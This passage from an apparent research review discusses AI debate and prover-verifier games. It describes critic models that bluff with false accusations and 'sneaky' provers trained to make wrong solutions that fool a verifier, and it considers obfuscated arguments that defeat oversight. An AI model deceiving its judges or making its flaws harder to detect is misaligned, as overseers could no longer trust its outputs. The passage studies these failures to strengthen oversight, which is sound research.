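Training therefore corrected the proposer but left the critic dishonest, mostly because of how each was rewarded. The proposer usually lost votes when its answer was wrong, so its instruction conflicted with its reward. The critic earned votes whenever the judge rejected a solution, so its instruction and reward conflicted only when the solution was wrong. As the proposer improved and more of its solutions were correct, the critic could more often satisfy both with a false accusation. A critic with ordinary instructions also bluffed against this judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a dishonest motive survived training.

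The result for the proposer gives limited support to the original claim about lies. On these problems, a model that could either solve the problem or defend a wrong answer learned to solve it. But the misalignment came from a sentence in the prompt. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave learned misalignment for later work. A model that had acquired a tendency to mislead during earlier training might not lose it so readily, or might answer correctly only while the reward depended on it.

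The proposer was free to give up the false answer, and it did so before it had learned to defend false answers well. This matters more for the question of obfuscation, because it means the experiment can't show how hard a wrong solution could become to refute if the model had to keep defending it.

### A prover that earns its reward only for wrong solutions

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, removed this freedom two years earlier. In their experiment, a large model (the prover) wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a smaller one (the verifier) scored them, with no opponent. The prover's task was to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family.

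For each problem and role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. Let V(z) be the verifier's score for solution z, and V′(z) that score minus the batch average. In the version that worked best, the sneaky prover's reward was

- V′(z) if the solution was wrong and scored above average,
- −V′(z) if it was correct and scored above average,
- −1 if it scored no better than average.

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the invented scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, their rewards are −1.5 and +0.5, and the other two get −1 each. The update therefore favours the wrong solution that the verifier scored above average and penalises the correct one.

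In each round of training, the researchers first trained a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, including some from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against it, usually stopping when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. The method needs the correct answers throughout, which would not be available in real oversight.

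The verifiers became harder to fool, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that they scored highly. To check this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to defeat a finished verifier. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round four.

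The wrong solutions that succeeded became subtler. In early rounds they contained several obvious mistakes and steps that did not follow. Later ones were mostly sound, with a single error such as a sentence of the problem translated into the wrong equation. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small parts of each solution for validity. The average score rose from round to round, but the lowest score stayed very low, which they take as a sign that GPT-4 could still detect the flaw.

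By that measure, the solutions were not obfuscated. A model of roughly the prover's class could find the weak spot by checking the parts one at a time, and the work grows only with the length of the solution. GPT-4 may sometimes have marked down a sound part, and because the measure takes the lowest of many scores, a single such error could distort it. Still, no other experiment came as close to testing whether a capable reader could locate the flaw in an optimized false argument.

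Contractors who judged solutions under a tight time limit were right about the sneaky ones comparatively often, but less often in later rounds of training. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, a flaw can become harder for a hurried person to see without becoming hard for a model to find through a thorough search. The difference may hardly matter to an overseer with little time, but a debate includes an opponent whose job is to do that search.

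A control experiment suggests that a wrong argument might also be hard to refute just because it is hard to read. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it wrote longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, and these eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, most clearly on problems that the prover could not solve reliably.

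Training for checkable solutions avoided this but gave up some accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose to reduce it by training one model to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. An honest debater similarly has to be right and to make its case in steps that the judge can follow.

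Grade-school mathematics leaves even less room for obfuscation than contest problems, so the experiment can't establish that wrong solutions to harder problems would also have detectable flaws. It does show that a model learns to make fewer and smaller errors when it has to defend wrong answers to a judge that keeps improving.

### A form of debate designed against obfuscation

In ordinary debate, the honest critic has to choose which step to attack, and an obfuscated argument makes that choice impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate so that the critic doesn't have to make it. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimate is furthest off, and the debate continues with that one until it reaches a claim simple enough to check.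 Both debaters' rewards depend on how good the estimates are. In the factoring example, the estimator knows that at least one of the two claims is false and could give each a probability of one half. The prover could gain from this only if it knew which estimate was too low, which would mean knowing where a factor lies, and it doesn't know that either. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as an opponent with similar computing power can't improve on its estimates.

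The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that an argument should not hinge on tiny changes in the estimates. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 90% chance, but that falls to about 37% if each step's chance is 99.9%. The verdict then depends on a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points per step, which no realistic estimator could judge reliably.

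In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the paper, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. A debater doesn't benefit from dishonesty even when an argument is unstable, but an honest debater whose only argument is long and fragile may be unable to win.

In the discussion under the post, Barnes praised the formal work but doubted that it should change anyone's view of obfuscation much. She argued that a judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then have lost the honest ones too. The problem she had described in 2020 was how to tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

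Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on this protocol, using questions about QuALITY stories. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, and the researchers later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. At the end of each debate, larger commercial models served as the oracle and checked the last subclaim by majority vote.

If the estimator gave a subclaim the probability p, and y was 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, its reward was

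−(y − p)².

The researchers updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, by reinforcement learning.

Neither learned much. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained prover's outputs have moved from those of the original model, stayed almost flat. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, with no upward trend. An estimator that labeled every subclaim true would be just as accurate if 60% of the subclaims were true. In the transcript Guan and Hou print from a run with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates stay near 0.5 at every level, although the estimator had access to the story. The prover's subclaims in that debate have little to do with the claim they are supposed to support.

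Guan and Hou write that the agents converged to strategies that exploited the estimator or to uninformative equilibria. They conclude that the incentives in the theory are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn, and that scale alone does not explain the failure.

The results don't support such a strong conclusion, because a prover that barely changed has not converged to an exploitative strategy. The smallest prover trained for at most 100 iterations, with an update every fifth iteration, so it received at most 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter run lasted 120 iterations, which allows 24 updates on the same schedule. By comparison, the critic in the experiment on MATH trained for about 50 steps before the share of correct verdicts fell sharply. The reward was also noisy. If a subclaim is unrelated to the answer, even a perfect check of it gives almost no information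 about whether the answer is correct.

Showing a structural mismatch would require models that can already break down a claim sensibly and estimate probabilities well, but still end up with bad strategies after substantial training. Guan and Hou list related limitations, including the small models, the shallow debates and the lack of any measure of obfuscation. They leave open whether larger experiments would be a better test, and say that their results do not refute the protocol.

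Their experiment provides almost no evidence about obfuscation in either direction. The debates were too shallow to hide a flaw in a long chain of reasoning, and the questions were about stories. The prover also never learned to win, so the protocol was never tested against a skilled dishonest opponent.

### Why cruder tactics came first

These experiments can be read as encouraging, because no language model in them seems to have discovered how to use obfuscated arguments. Emphatic language and false accusations emerge without being taught and work on many questions, whereas an obfuscated argument has to be built anew for each question. Barnes and Christiano believed that making such an argument took no more skill than debating honestly, but their evidence came from human debaters. Kenton and colleagues' proposer was instructed to answer wrongly but had less difficulty answering correctly.

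Barnes thinks the problem may be rare in practice. In the same discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she writes that her recipe for building an obfuscated argument for any claim may not work, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is organized, and that honest debaters may usually have a compact and stable argument available. She also suggests that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that their case would not depend on one doubtful step.

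The less encouraging reading is that the debaters never needed obfuscation to win. If a critic can win by using capital letters, training gives it no incentive to learn a harder strategy. Most of the judges were weak, most of the training runs were short, and the tasks allowed direct refutation. Irving, who co-invented both debate and the new protocol, takes a similar view. He replied to Barnes that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets that probe for it.

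Jacob Pfau, who also worked on Arcadia Alignment's experiments, proposed one such dataset in that discussion. The debaters would see a proof from a textbook and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so checking it for errors would not help. The honest debater would have to explain why its version is more natural. This would test how often an honest debater has a stable argument for this kind of judgment, which resembles those behind research advice.

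The two readings are compatible because they concern different stages. The experiments are fairly good evidence that crude tactics appear first when the judge is easy to fool. They are weak evidence about what comes next, because only Google DeepMind's debate runs kept a judge largely reliable through long training, and those runs used contest mathematics. In those runs, the word limit and the stronger judge removed the critic's easiest tricks. No obfuscated argument appeared in the published transcripts, which slightly supports the encouraging reading.

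Improving the judge could also change which tactics are worth learning, because when a crude tactic stops working, subtler ones become relatively more rewarding. Only Kirchner and colleagues' experiment followed this process over several rounds, with better verifiers each time. The wrong solutions that the verifiers still accepted had fewer and less visible flaws.
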